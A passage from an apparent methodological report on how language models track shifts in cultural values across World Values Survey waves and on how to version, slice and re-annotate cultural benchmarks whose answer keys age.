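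The Bangladeshi question on army rule illustrates the calculation. Suppose a model, given the country but no year, predicts 5, 20, 25 and 50 percent for the four answers from "very good" to "very bad". This prediction is 0.14 from the real answers of 1996 and 0.11 from those of 2018, so the model's default period, the survey year its undated answer most resembles, is narrowly 2018. Suppose also that the model repeats this prediction when the tester names 1996, but predicts 7, 24, 25 and 44 percent when the tester names 2018. The two dated predictions are 0.05 apart, whereas real opinion moved by 0.25. The model therefore captures about a fifth of the change, which a tester would miss by checking only the default period, where the model looks fairly current.

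### Forty countries on the cultural map

Daryani and colleagues asked four models about the ten indicators behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models were Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The study covered the 40 countries that took part in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and in at least two of the three waves before it. This gave 134 country-waves (one country in one wave), with interviews from about 1999 to 2023. They asked each question ten times, averaged the predictions and placed the averages on the map with the same arithmetic they used for the survey data.

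When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 map units from the countries' latest positions. Naming the country cut the distance to between 0.153 and 0.238. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so these answers are good, though far from exact. Accuracy varied more between countries than between models, with average errors ranging from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors.

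| Model | Distance from latest survey | Countries closest to newest wave, of 36 | Average lag of default period (years) | Share of movement captured | Reversals reproduced, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 20 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 13 | 7.0 | 0.45 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 15 | 6.0 | 0.58 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 21 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 0 |

More accurate models were not necessarily more current. Qwen placed countries least accurately, but its answers were closest to the newest wave more often than any other model's. Claude was the second most accurate and had the longest lag. For Gemini and Qwen, the median lag was zero, so their average lag came entirely from a minority of countries with long lags.

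Daryani and colleagues measured how much change the models captured by comparing the distance each model predicted a country had moved between its first and last survey years with the distance it really moved. The shares in the table come from ten countries that moved in a clear direction, and every model fell well short of the full distance. Across all 36 countries that moved appreciably, Claude and GPT still fell short, but the shortfall for Gemini and Qwen was no longer statistically clear. The models usually got the general direction right, with the predicted movement less than 90 degrees from the real one for 83 to 92 percent of the countries.

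Getting the direction right is easy, however, because most of these countries moved towards secular and self-expression values. A model that pushed every country that way would score well without any information about a particular country's history. So Daryani and colleagues broke each path into steps from one wave to the next and measured how well each predicted step matched the real one, on a scale from −1 (opposite direction) to 1 (same direction). Then they shuffled the model's steps, so that its step for 2005 to 2012, for example, was compared with the country's actual step for 2012 to 2017. If a model has the timing right, shuffling should lower the match.

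Gemini's average match fell from 0.40 to 0.28, and Claude's fell from 0.35 to 0.27, a drop that was only just significant. GPT's smaller drop could be due to chance, and Qwen's match did not change, although Qwen had captured the largest share of the movement. Most countries have only two steps, so there is little to shuffle. Among the 14 countries with three steps, the drop was larger, and GPT's became significant too. When the researchers left out the nine countries for which the survey lacked some of the indicators, only Gemini's drop was significant. These models therefore contain some information about timing, but not much, and the amount may depend on the model.

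The models had even more trouble reproducing reversals, in which a country's values moved one way and then turned back. This happened in six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), which gives 24 cases across the four models. The researchers counted a reversal as reproduced if the model turned by at least 120 degrees at the right wave and covered at least half the real distance around the turn. Only four cases met both conditions: Claude and GPT for Japan, GPT for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan. In three others, the model turned sharply enough at the right wave but covered too little of the distance: 48 percent for Claude on India, 44 percent for Gemini on Japan and 19 percent for Claude on Zimbabwe.

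### The survey's own uncertainty

This kind of test relies on the survey path being accurate, so Daryani and colleagues checked how certain each country's path was before classifying it. They measured the path's straightness, which is the distance from start to finish divided by the path's full length. Straightness is 1 for a straight line and near 0 for a path that returns to its starting point. They redrew the survey respondents at random 2,000 times and recalculated the path each time. A country counted as directional only if the whole range of plausible straightness values lay above 0.7, and as a possible reversal only if the whole range lay below 0.5.

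Ten countries, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, qualified as directional. Seven appeared to reverse, but the researchers dropped Vietnam because a separate index of the same values showed an almost straight path there. Four countries (Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus) were stable, moving less than 0.13 units per decade. The remaining 20, including China and the United States, were ambiguous, so for half the sample the survey data are not enough to determine what kind of path a model should reproduce.

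The number of stable countries, four, also depends on the limit chosen. A limit of 0.10 units per decade would give two, and 0.16 would give at least twelve, because many countries moved only slightly more than the chosen limit. Sampling error makes a path look longer than it is. In all four models, the stable countries moved further than in the survey, with medians of 0.113 to 0.170 units against 0.097. The models may show change that did not happen, but four countries are too few to be sure.

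### One question at a time

A position on the map combines many answers, so opposite errors on two questions can cancel out. Saha and colleagues avoided this by comparing answers question by question, and had far more cases. They tested six models: Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen.

The researchers first separated failure to follow change from ignorance of a country. For each question in each country, they asked the model for an undated prediction and measured its distance from the survey year it matched best. They kept the three-quarters of cases with the smallest distances. Questions with more survey years have more chances of a close match, so they ranked cases only against others with the same number of years. This knowledge filter left 7,767 pairs of years for each model. The results therefore describe the questions on which models do best, though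 they looked much the same for Llama when the researchers kept half the cases or all of them.

If a model follows changes in opinion, its prediction for the older year should be closest to the older answers and its prediction for the newer year closest to the newer ones. Among pairs in which opinion had shifted, this happened only 9 to 15 percent of the time. In 80 to 87 percent, both predictions were closest to the same year's answers. Models predicted exactly the same answer for both years in 10 to 56 percent of pairs, depending on the model and the size of the shift.

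The models were less accurate when opinion had shifted more. Both predictions were within 0.10 of the real answers for 54 to 80 percent of stable pairs, but for only 10 to 20 percent of pairs with very strong shifts. When a model did change its answer on a very strong shift, it typically got the direction right but predicted only 26 to 40 percent of the actual change. The models also predicted a noticeable change in about a third of the cases where real opinion had stayed the same.

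On a question about how important religion is in people's lives, Llama mispredicted the change in opinion in a different way for each of four countries. For the United States, it predicted a change in the right direction but too small. It predicted no change for Australia, though opinion there had moved. It got the direction wrong for India and overestimated the change in South Korea. No single correction, such as doubling every predicted change, would fix all four errors.

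Naming a year helped little overall. It brought the prediction closer to that year's answers for 20 to 44 percent of items and pushed it further away for a similar share. On stable and moderately shifted questions, using the undated prediction for both years would have been more accurate. On questions with very strong shifts, naming the older year reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.05 on average, but naming the newer year gave no such benefit. Daryani and colleagues also found that adding the latest survey year to a prompt that already named the country changed the error by less than 0.01. Adding "in 2026" to a prompt is therefore unlikely to make the answer much more current.

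Accuracy differs between topics and regions mainly where opinion has moved a lot. On democracy and political engagement, both predictions were accurate for 71 percent of stable pairs but only 17 percent of pairs with strong or very strong shifts. On family questions, accuracy on large shifts was 40 percent. In the World Values Survey data, accuracy on stable questions was nearly the same for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa, at 71 to 73 percent. On large shifts it fell to 35 percent for Western countries, 19 percent for sub-Saharan Africa, and 16 percent for both the Middle East and North Africa and South and Southeast Asia. The gap was much smaller in the other survey, the International Social Survey Programme, so its size is uncertain. Still, a tester who checks only stable questions could wrongly conclude that a model serves Egypt as well as Canada,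 because the test would leave out the questions on which Egyptian opinion has moved.

### How an average hides lag in single countries

An earlier study, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), appears more reassuring. It compared models' undated predictions with the fifth, sixth and seventh waves of the World Values Survey, on 75 questions common to all three, and found that the models fitted the newest wave best.

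Daryani and colleagues also found that, averaged over countries, every model was closest to the newest wave, and the fit got worse with each older one. Yet for individual countries, the newest wave was the best match only 36 to 58 percent of the time. Both results can be true because a large difference in one country can outweigh small differences in others. Suppose a model is 0.05 from the newest survey in one country and 0.22 in two others, while its distances from the previous survey are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20. The model looks current on average, at 0.16 from the newest survey and 0.22 from the previous one, but in two of the three countries its answers are closer to the previous survey.

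The choice of countries also favoured the newest wave. Liu and colleagues wanted countries that the models already represented well, so for each model they kept those where it did about as well as a worldwide average of human answers would. They made this choice using the seventh wave, so a country was more likely to be included if the model happened to fit that wave closely, regardless of its fit to earlier ones. Only five of their eight models had enough such countries, with five to eight each. The countries included Germany, Japan and New Zealand, but none in Africa or South Asia.

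The two studies disagree about Thailand. It was among the countries that Liu and colleagues' models fitted best, over 144 questions. Daryani and colleagues' models, tested with ten indicators, placed it less accurately than any other country. The studies also used different models, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. A tester should therefore report lag for a named set of questions rather than say that a model is so many years behind on Thailand as a whole.

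### How much of the lag is real

An average lag of 4.5 to 7.0 years does not prove that models are out of date. No survey is later than the newest one, so a model can never come out ahead of it, and any inaccuracy adds to the apparent lag. Picking a survey wave at random for each of the 36 countries would select the newest one about 30 percent of the time and give an average lag of roughly eight years.

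Gemini and Qwen did clearly better than that, so something pulls their answers towards the present. Claude, with 36 percent and 7.0 years, is hard to distinguish from a random choice. On average, its placements were almost as close to the previous wave (0.184) as to the newest (0.180). The same caution applies to ChronoCulture, where the newest year was the closest match for only 46 to 48 percent of undated predictions. For Llama, on questions with only two survey years, the newer one was the closer match 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

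A fixed bias can also look like lag. Claude, Gemini and GPT all placed countries about 0.05 units too far towards traditional values. If a country has become more secular, this bias moves a model's answer closer to older survey results, even if everything the model learned about the country is recent. A tester can tell bias from lag by checking countries that have become more traditional. A model with this bias will place them too far towards traditional values, while a model that lags will place them too far towards secular ones.

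The evidence that models reproduce only part of the change in a society's values is stronger than the evidence that they are stuck at a particular earlier date. Two teams found this partial change using different models and largely different questions, and the finding does not depend on which year best matches a model's answers. A figure such as "seven years behind" should therefore not go into a maintenance schedule as if it were a measured age.

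### Old text and other explanations

The most obvious reason for a model's picture of a society to be out of date is that its training text is old. Developers usually announce a cut-off date, after which they collected no more text, but a model can draw mainly on older material. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cut-off for a source as the date that its knowledge of that source best matches. To find it, they collected versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles for every month from 2016 to 2023, and measured which month's versions the model predicted most easily.

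The RedPajama models' training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the models best matched articles from mid-2019. This is because the data also included large collections of web pages, which contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles, and deduplication programs miss copies with small differences. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama dated from before 2023. Results from models trained on another collection, the Pile, support this explanation. Those models clearly matched the Pile's March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which its makers had included three times. When developers removed the repeats and trained again, the effective cut-off moved earlier.

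Tests on news events give similar results for newer models. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about events reported between 2021 and 2025 and looked for the event dates at which scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4, whose cut-off Anthropic gives as January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. OpenAI declares a cut-off of July 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B, but its scores fell for events from September 2023 onwards. Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, since Claude declined to answer nearly half the questions about the middle period, and a refusal does not prove that the model lacks the information.

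However, a cut-off date alone cannot explain the cultural results. Pęzik and colleagues put the first drop for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3, three of the models in ChronoCulture, in September or October 2023. The newest survey answers in ChronoCulture are from 2022, and many are several years older. These models had seen text from after the surveys, yet their undated answers still matched an earlier year more than half the time. If training text is the cause, it must be because there is so much old text rather than because new text is missing.

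A mixture of old and new text would explain why a model's answers fall somewhere between past and present opinion, why its predictions for different years stay close together, and why it smooths out reversals. But it does not explain why models predict change where there was none. Models may also have learned a general story of modernisation that they apply to countries it does not fit. Daryani and colleagues' shuffling test is consistent with this idea, at least for Qwen, whose predictions moved countries a long way in the usual direction without tracking when the changes happened.

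Lack of text in the local language is a weaker explanation. Japanese, Korean and Chinese are well represented on the web, as Daryani and colleagues point out, but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were among the countries placed worst.

To explain the opposite result, a close fit to the newest survey wave, Liu and colleagues suggested that present-day people rate models' answers during training and that recent text is more plentiful online. Both causes are plausible, but they tested neither. A direct test would train otherwise identical models on text from different periods, with and without the later human ratings, and ask each model the same survey questions. None of these studies did that, so the cause of the lag in cultural answers is still inferred from research on factual answers.

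### What a model stores and what a prompt brings out

A model may have learned about a change and still not use it when it answers. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) showed this for facts in *Set the Clock*. They collected 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. LLaMA 2, whose training text ran up to September 2022, scored highest against the answers for 2019.

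They then fine-tuned the model on the correct 2022 answers to questions it already had some chance of getting right. Its score on other questions, measured against the 2022 answers, rose by up to 62 percent, even though the prompts did not mention a year. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages, so the model could not have learned their answers from the fine-tuning. It must have already stored many of the newer facts but given older ones by default. Fine-tuning towards 2010 also worked, nearly tripling the score on that year's answers.

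It is not known whether the same is true of attitudes. Many pages state outright who holds an office in a given year, which is a single fact, but the share of Moroccans who trust religious institutions appears in few places and is mostly implicit. Daryani and colleagues note that the failure of a year in the prompt shows only that a simple instruction does not bring out the history, and some of it may still be in the model. In ChronoCulture, the year did make a difference for very strong shifts, which suggests that the model does contain some of this history.

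Other changes to the prompt make a larger difference than the year. When Liu and colleagues asked about China in English without naming the country, the average distance from the real answers was 0.19. Adding five examples of real Chinese survey results and an instruction to answer as a person from China would reduced it to 0.14, and translating the whole prompt into Chinese reduced it further to 0.12. Using the local language helped in over 82 percent of the combinations of model, country and prompt they tried. Because the examples give the model new information as well as drawing out what it already knew, the gain doesn't show how much it already knew. But the results show that a model tested in English can look worse than it would to a user in China writing in Chinese.

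A maintainer may not need new training data if better prompts bring out current answers, because the model already has the information. If no prompt works, the model probably needs new material. Testing can reasonably start with the plain prompts that ordinary users would write, since these show the behaviour users see. The items that fail can then be retested with the local language, real examples and explicit dates.

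### Old surveys and new models

The survey data used in these tests is itself several years old, so a model that matched the seventh wave perfectly could be just as out of date. A model with an accurate picture of 2025 would lose marks wherever opinion had changed since the interviews. The problem is worst for questions on which opinion changes quickly, which are the ones a maintainer most needs answered. For those, a small new survey in the country concerned is more useful than another comparison with the seventh wave.

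Predicting survey answers is also a different task from giving advice. A model might correctly estimate how many people in China find divorce justifiable and still suggest an old-fashioned reply to the depressed friend in Chengdu, or it might get the estimate wrong and suggest an up-to-date reply. Neither team tested advice, and both treated each country as a single population, so a model could be up to date on the national average but years behind on young people or a minority. The test can flag a topic for attention, but the maintainer then has to check the model's replies on that topic with people who live in that country.

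Newer models may do better, but the results for two OpenAI models in ChronoCulture were mixed. GPT-5.4 was more accurate than the older GPT-4o. It got both years right for 80 percent of stable pairs, compared with 67 percent for GPT-4o, and for 20 percent of very strong shifts, compared with 14 percent. It was also much less likely to give the same answer for both years. However, its undated predictions matched the newest survey no more often than GPT-4o's (46 percent against 47), and when it changed its answer on a very strong shift, it captured a smaller share of the real change. A newer model can therefore be more accurate about specific years without its undated predictions being more current, so a maintainer has to repeat the test each time the model changes.

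## Divide the benchmark into slices and version it

When a maintainer tests a new model, the benchmark's answer key may be out of date. A lower score can mean that the model got worse, that a cultural norm changed, or that someone corrected the key. To tell these apart, the maintainer has to know how old each recorded answer is and which version of the benchmark was used for each score.

### How many recorded answers go wrong

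The best measurements of benchmark ageing concern facts. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) selected questions whose answers can change from five popular tests of factual knowledge. In July 2025 they compared the answer keys with current answers from the web. One key still named China as the most populous country, though India had overtaken it.

| Benchmark | Released | Items whose answer can change | Share of those outdated | Share of all items outdated |
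|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 64% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 37% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28% | 3.2% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The figure for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, is probably too high. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer on 77.8 percent of BoolQ's changeable items. On 17.1 percent of these items, that answer was wrong under the old key. On the other 60.7 percent, the current answer also matched the old key, so at most 39.3 percent of the keys can be outdated. Some answers from the web searches were also wrong. Human checkers accepted only about 90 percent of a sample.

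Outdated answer keys most penalize models with current knowledge. GPT-4o-mini gave more of the current answers than the other seven models, and it lost marks for correct answers on 17 to 24 percent of the changeable items. On TruthfulQA, this lowered its total score by about 4.5 points.

A benchmark's release date is a poor guide to which items need checking. Natural Questions dates from 2019 but has the smallest share of outdated answers among the changeable items, while SelfAware came out in 2023 but uses questions from datasets several years older. Jiang and colleagues left out questions of opinion, so their figures don't cover norms. A cultural benchmark probably has a larger share of changeable items, because much of its content is about attitudes and manners.

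### What each item should record

To check an item's age and scope, a tester needs a record of where its answer came from. For the message from the depressed friend in Chengdu, the record might look like this.

| Field | Example entry | What a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| Collection date | Answers from May 2026, public since September 2026 | Whether the answer is due for a recheck |
| Place | Chengdu | Whether the item suits users elsewhere in China |
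| Population | Residents aged 18 to 75 | Which groups are missing |
| Language variety | Informal Sichuanese Mandarin | Whether a model failed on the dialect or on the norm |
| Author | A counsellor from Chengdu | Whose idea of a fitting reply shaped the options |
| Translation route | Chinese original, English version by one translator | Whether both versions ask the same thing |
| Annotators | 100 people, with ages, recruitment method and individual answers | Whether a later panel resembles this one |
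| Social conditions | A national campaign on depression the month before | Whether the answers may reflect a passing mood |

Bagheri Nezhad recommends documenting most of this, including authorship, translation and the communities represented, but omits the collection date. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) come closer to covering it in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, where they suggest that a store of cultural knowledge should model each entry's provenance and its temporal stability, meaning how long the entry is likely to remain accurate.

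The social conditions matter because an event can change what an item means. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a British word for ham that became a political insult. It also cites research showing that some terms for Asian communities became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic. An annotator's judgement of a post containing such a term is hard to interpret without knowing the year and the circumstances.

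The World Values Survey keeps some of these records for its own data. Version 5.0.0 of the seventh-wave dataset lists the countries that departed from face-to-face interviews, such as Canada and the Netherlands, which used web forms. Japan was on the list in version 3.0.0, for using web and postal forms, but is not in version 5.0.0. The metadata can therefore change too, so they need their own version numbers. The World Values Survey also required national teams to translate the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15 percent of the population. Speakers of a smaller language, such as Yi in China, may have answered in their second language or not at all, and the country label alone would not show this.

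### Slices and their size

Any of these fields can define a slice. A maintainer can score a model on all the items from Chengdu, or all the items that annotators judged before 2024, and see whether it does worse on those than on the rest. Combining fields shows more precisely where a model does badly, but it leaves fewer items in each slice. A benchmark of 10,000 items from 20 places, on five topics and from four periods, has 400 combinations with an average of 25 items each. If a model gets 80 percent of 25 items right, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, compared with about 4 points for the same score on 400 items.

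The maintainer should therefore set a minimum size in advance and merge any slice that falls below it. Di Bonaventura and colleagues did something similar when they tested how well 20 models detect hate speech in Reddit posts from 2011 to 2022. They scored each year separately but dropped the years before 2017 for lack of data.

They then checked whether the models that did best on four ordinary hate-speech benchmarks also did best on the yearly slices. The rank correlations were weak and negative, between −0.15 and −0.28. A second test, with newly coined words, gave correlations from −0.31 to 0.19. With only 20 models, all eight 90 percent intervals include zero, so the results neither establish nor rule out a modest relationship. The Reddit posts came from a Singaporean dataset, so part of the mismatch may be due to place rather than time.

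Scores can also change from year to year because the slices contain different mixes of posts. This explains most of the fall in GPT-4o's F1 score for detecting hateful posts, from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. F1 combines the share of hateful posts that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, so it falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if the model is just as good at spotting them. One small model labelled essentially everything harmless, and we can infer from its scores that about half the 2017 posts were hateful, compared with only about 29 percent of the 2022 posts. If GPT-4o had gone on catching 80 percent of hateful posts and raising false alarms on 30 percent of the others, which fits its 2017 scores, its F1 would still have dropped to about 0.63. A maintainer who compares periods should give each the same mix of topics and answers, or weight the items until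 they match.

### Releasing a new version

Suppose a maintainer publishes 1,000 items in 2026 as version 1. Even fixing a typo requires a new release, version 1.1.

The maintainer sets aside perhaps 300 items as linking items, which keep the same wording and keys in later versions. They should cover the same communities and topics as the whole benchmark, in the same proportions. The other 700 items form the rotating part. At each refresh, annotators judge the items due for a check, and new items replace retired ones.

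It helps to store the recorded answers separately from the questions, as Dev and colleagues recommend. One record of how people in Chengdu judged the two replies can supply both the key for a multiple-choice question and the marking guide for an open one. When the norm changes, the maintainer only has to update the record once. The question's text may also need updating. Each BoolQ question comes with a passage, and some passages contain outdated facts. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with current facts 2.7 points more often than with the old keys when it was tested without the passages, but 12.2 points less often when it was given them. Updating the key but not the passage would therefore penalise models for answering from the passage.

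The maintainer should write the rules for retiring items before seeing any model's scores, because it is tempting to drop items that a favoured model gets wrong. Good reasons to retire an item are that the behaviour it asks about has disappeared, the question is ambiguous, or its text has leaked into training data. Disagreement among annotators is not enough, since the community may really be divided. In that case the answer key should give the distribution of answers instead of a single correct one.

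A change log then lists every altered item with the date and the reason. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), which covers a benchmark of games, gives each game a version code and lists the old and new codes side by side. An April 2026 entry also records that the scoring standard for each level changed from the second-best human player to the median one. The same play can now earn a higher score, which a reader without the log could mistake for progress.

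A cultural benchmark's log also has to separate corrected mistakes from changed norms. If annotators misread a question in 2026, every score that used their answer needs correcting. But if the norm changed in 2028, the 2026 answer was correct at the time and should stay in version 1. Old versions can then supply answers to historical questions, such as which reply people in Chengdu preferred in 2026. After several releases, the maintainer could test change alignment on everyday manners, for which long-running surveys are scarce.

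### One model, two scores

Suppose a model scores 80 percent on version 1, and re-annotation then changes 100 of the 1,000 answer keys. The model had 90 of those items right under the old keys but gets 4 right under the new ones. Its score drops to 71.4 percent on version 2, though the model has not changed. Its successor scores 76 percent on version 2, for example by getting 50 of the changed items right and doing equally well on the rest.

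| Model and version | 900 unchanged items | 100 changed items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, version 1 | 710 | 90 | 80% |
| Old model, version 2 | 710 | 4 | 71.4% |
| New model, version 2 | 710 | 50 | 76% |

The new model scores 4.6 points higher than the old one on the same keys, but comparing their published scores, 76 and 80, makes it look 4 points worse.

Keeping the benchmark unchanged would have led to the same error. The new model gives the current answer on 50 of the changed items, so it can match the old keys on at most 50 of them. Its score on version 1 would be at most 76 percent, and the more up-to-date model would again look worse.

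Re-scoring an old model takes almost no work if the maintainer has kept its answers, because only the answer keys have changed. Each release should therefore include scores for earlier models under the new keys. If a question's wording has changed, the maintainer has to run the old model again.

### Eleven qualities instead of ten

The World Values Survey has also had a version break, in the list from which respondents pick up to five qualities for children to learn. The list had ten entries in Waves 4 and 5. Wave 6 added self-expression, and Wave 7 replaced it with good manners, which was placed first on the list. These details come from the supplement by Daryani and colleagues, but their main text says the list grew from ten entries to eleven in Wave 7. A note in King's College London's *Parenting priorities* is consistent with the supplement.

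The new first entry meant that the four qualities used for the cultural map each moved down one place. A program that still read the first entry as independence would have counted good manners instead, and it would have read determination as religious faith. The map counts determination and religious faith in opposite directions, so people who valued determination would have made their country look more traditional.

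Daryani and colleagues avoided this by giving the models each wave's own list and recording the positions of the four qualities in it. They also used each wave's own wording for a question about happiness, in which one answer changed from "quite happy" to "rather happy" after Wave 4. If half or more of a country's respondents had no answer for an item in at least one wave, the researchers dropped that item for the country in every wave, for both the survey and the models. Nine countries lost items. Iraq kept only 8 of the 13 components, so its position is less certain, but it is based on the same components in every wave.

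These steps ensure that a model and a survey respondent face the same question. They do not make Wave 5 fully comparable with Wave 7, because good manners was added to the list while the limit stayed at five choices. UK Values' *Good manners, obedience and unselfishness* reports that good manners is one of the two most popular qualities in the United Kingdom. Suppose 60 percent of people choose it and everyone still makes five choices. The ten older qualities then lose 6 points each on average, although nobody has come to value them less. That loss exceeds the tolerance of 0.05 in the earlier refresh calculations. Because the new option tends to lower the shares of the older qualities, a rise is easier to trust than a fall. King's College London reports such a rise in the share of the British public choosing independence, from 43 to 53 percent. Giving half the sample the old list would measure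 the effect of the new option directly.

### How living benchmarks handle change

Some general benchmarks already change on a schedule. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a test of about 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, language and other skills. Each update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole test is renewed in roughly six months. The maintainers replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and keep new questions private for a month. They limit the leaderboard to about 50 models and run all of them on the new questions, rather than using linking items.

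White and colleagues report a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions, while average scores fell by about 1.2 percent over two updates. This suggests that small updates preserve the rankings, but successive versions shared around nine-tenths of their questions, so the rankings had little room to change. They might change more if every question were replaced. By May 2026, the leaderboard had grown from six categories to seven, according to *Position* (2026). If the overall score is still a plain average of the categories, each now counts for a seventh instead of a sixth, so a model's overall score can change even if its results on the original six do not.

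Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes and by how well they carry out tasks, changes its scoring rules as well as its data. Until September 2026, its steerability score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge. Arena explains the change in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) and promises to recalculate past scores.

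In May, Arena also began counting votes from a new source, ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. These votes favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to its statistical model to keep the biases from distorting the estimated scores. A cultural benchmark that changes its annotation panel could adjust for differences between the old and new panels in much the same way, provided both panels judge some of the same items.

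A benchmark with "live" in its name may not do any of this. In *LiveCultureBench* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the word refers to a simulated town where models act as residents and an automatic judge checks for breaches of social norms. The abstract mentions no plan to update those norms.

### Leaked questions and changed norms

LiveBench replaces questions mainly because published ones end up in training data, which lets a model score well on questions it has memorized. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, addresses the same problem by dating its questions. Testers can then use only those published after a model's training cut-off, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru.

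The maintainer should replace a leaked question, because its answer is still right but it no longer tests whether the model could have worked that answer out. When a norm changes, the question may still be good and only the answer wrong, so the maintainer should put the same question to people again. Replacing it would destroy the evidence of change. The maintainer needs to know when an item became public to check for leaks, and when people last judged it to check for changed norms. An item can pass one check and fail the other. For example, if a maintainer writes new questions in 2026 from survey answers collected in 2017, no model has seen the questions, but the answers are nine years old.

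Retiring the easiest tasks, as LiveBench does, would also harm a cultural benchmark. An item about a norm that every model answers correctly reveals little today, but if the norm later changes, the same item will show which models reflect the change.

### Can scores stay comparable?

If every release has different questions and keys, nobody can tell whether a rise in scores comes from better models or an easier test. Freezing the keys doesn't fully solve this, since frozen keys can also rank models wrongly, as the earlier example shows. When the keys change, saved answers can be re-scored, and when the questions change, old models can be run again. But a model can't be rerun if its developer has withdrawn it.

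In that case, the maintainer can compare the two models on the linking items alone, since both have answered them. School examiners use the same method to compare pupils who sat different papers. The comparison is less precise than one on the full test. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 15 percent of the items. With 300 linking items, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 4.4 points, so a 4-point lead could be chance. With 1,000 linking items, the margin is about 2.4 points.

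Linking items can drift too. If the norm has changed on 30 of the 300 items but the answer keys have not, a model that gives the old answers can score up to 10 points higher than one that gives the current answers. Leaks instead favor newer models, which are more likely to have seen the items in training. The two errors may partly cancel, making the comparison look sound when it is not. Keeping the linking items private reduces leaks but does not prevent drift.

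Model scores alone may not reveal drift. If newer models improve on most linking items but get worse on a few, the maintainer should check those few. But if all models lag behind the same change, as the survey tests suggest they often do, they will keep giving the old answer and the item will still seem valid. The maintainer therefore has to survey people again and remove linking items whose answers have changed by more than noise would explain.

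That repair keeps only the items on which opinion has stayed stable. In ChronoCulture, models were much more accurate on such questions than on those where opinion had shifted a lot. A trend based on linking items can therefore show steady progress while models fail on questions where opinion is changing. Maintainers should publish this trend alongside the score on the current version and say which topics the linking items no longer cover.

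The set of linking items also shrinks. If a tenth of them drop out at each release, 300 become about 177 after five releases. The maintainer can add new ones so that each pair of neighbouring versions shares 300 items, but a comparison between 2026 and 2031 then has to pass through five links. If the links' errors are independent, a margin of error of 4.4 points per link grows to nearly 10 points over all five. Open-weight models can avoid this problem, because anyone who has kept the files can run a 2026 model on the 2031 questions. Including a few of these models in every release gives the maintainer fixed points of comparison that no developer can withdraw.

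## Re-annotate old items and collect new ones

When a maintainer has an old item re-annotated, the totals can differ even if the norm hasn't changed, because people answer the same question differently on different days and a second panel rarely resembles the first. Most of the work therefore goes into making the annotation rounds comparable.

### Which items and which people

The maintainer should first re-annotate items on which an outdated answer could harm someone, such as how to reply to a friend who mentions suicide, and then items that have passed their refresh interval or drawn complaints. A random sample of the remaining items is also worth re-annotating. Without it, the maintainer can't tell how many answers changed in items nobody suspected, and may misread the changes in the suspect items.

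*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) illustrates that second danger. Two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity, including some on which their first scores had differed by more than 50 points. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own earlier scores, and scores changed most for the texts with the largest initial gaps. Part of this is probably regression to the mean, because an unusually large gap is partly due to chance and will usually shrink on rescoring. A maintainer who rechecks only the oddest items will find them less odd and may mistake that for a change in norms.

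Asking the original annotators again makes change easier to detect. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators in Chengdu thought it better to suggest a walk to the depressed friend than to ask about the depression. Two years later, 15 of them have switched to asking and 5 of the others have switched to the walk, so 45 now prefer the walk. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4 percent of the time. With two separate panels of 100, a fall from 55 to 45 could easily be chance.

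But the original annotators gradually stop representing the community. A panel of adults recruited in 2026 contains nobody who turned 18 later, and many members will not come back. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) planned to question people in five sessions over about two weeks, paying them 12 dollars an hour. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and only 132 in all five. It makes sense to take the new recorded answer from a fresh sample and to ask the original annotators who do return to explain why it differs from the old one.

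### Running the second round

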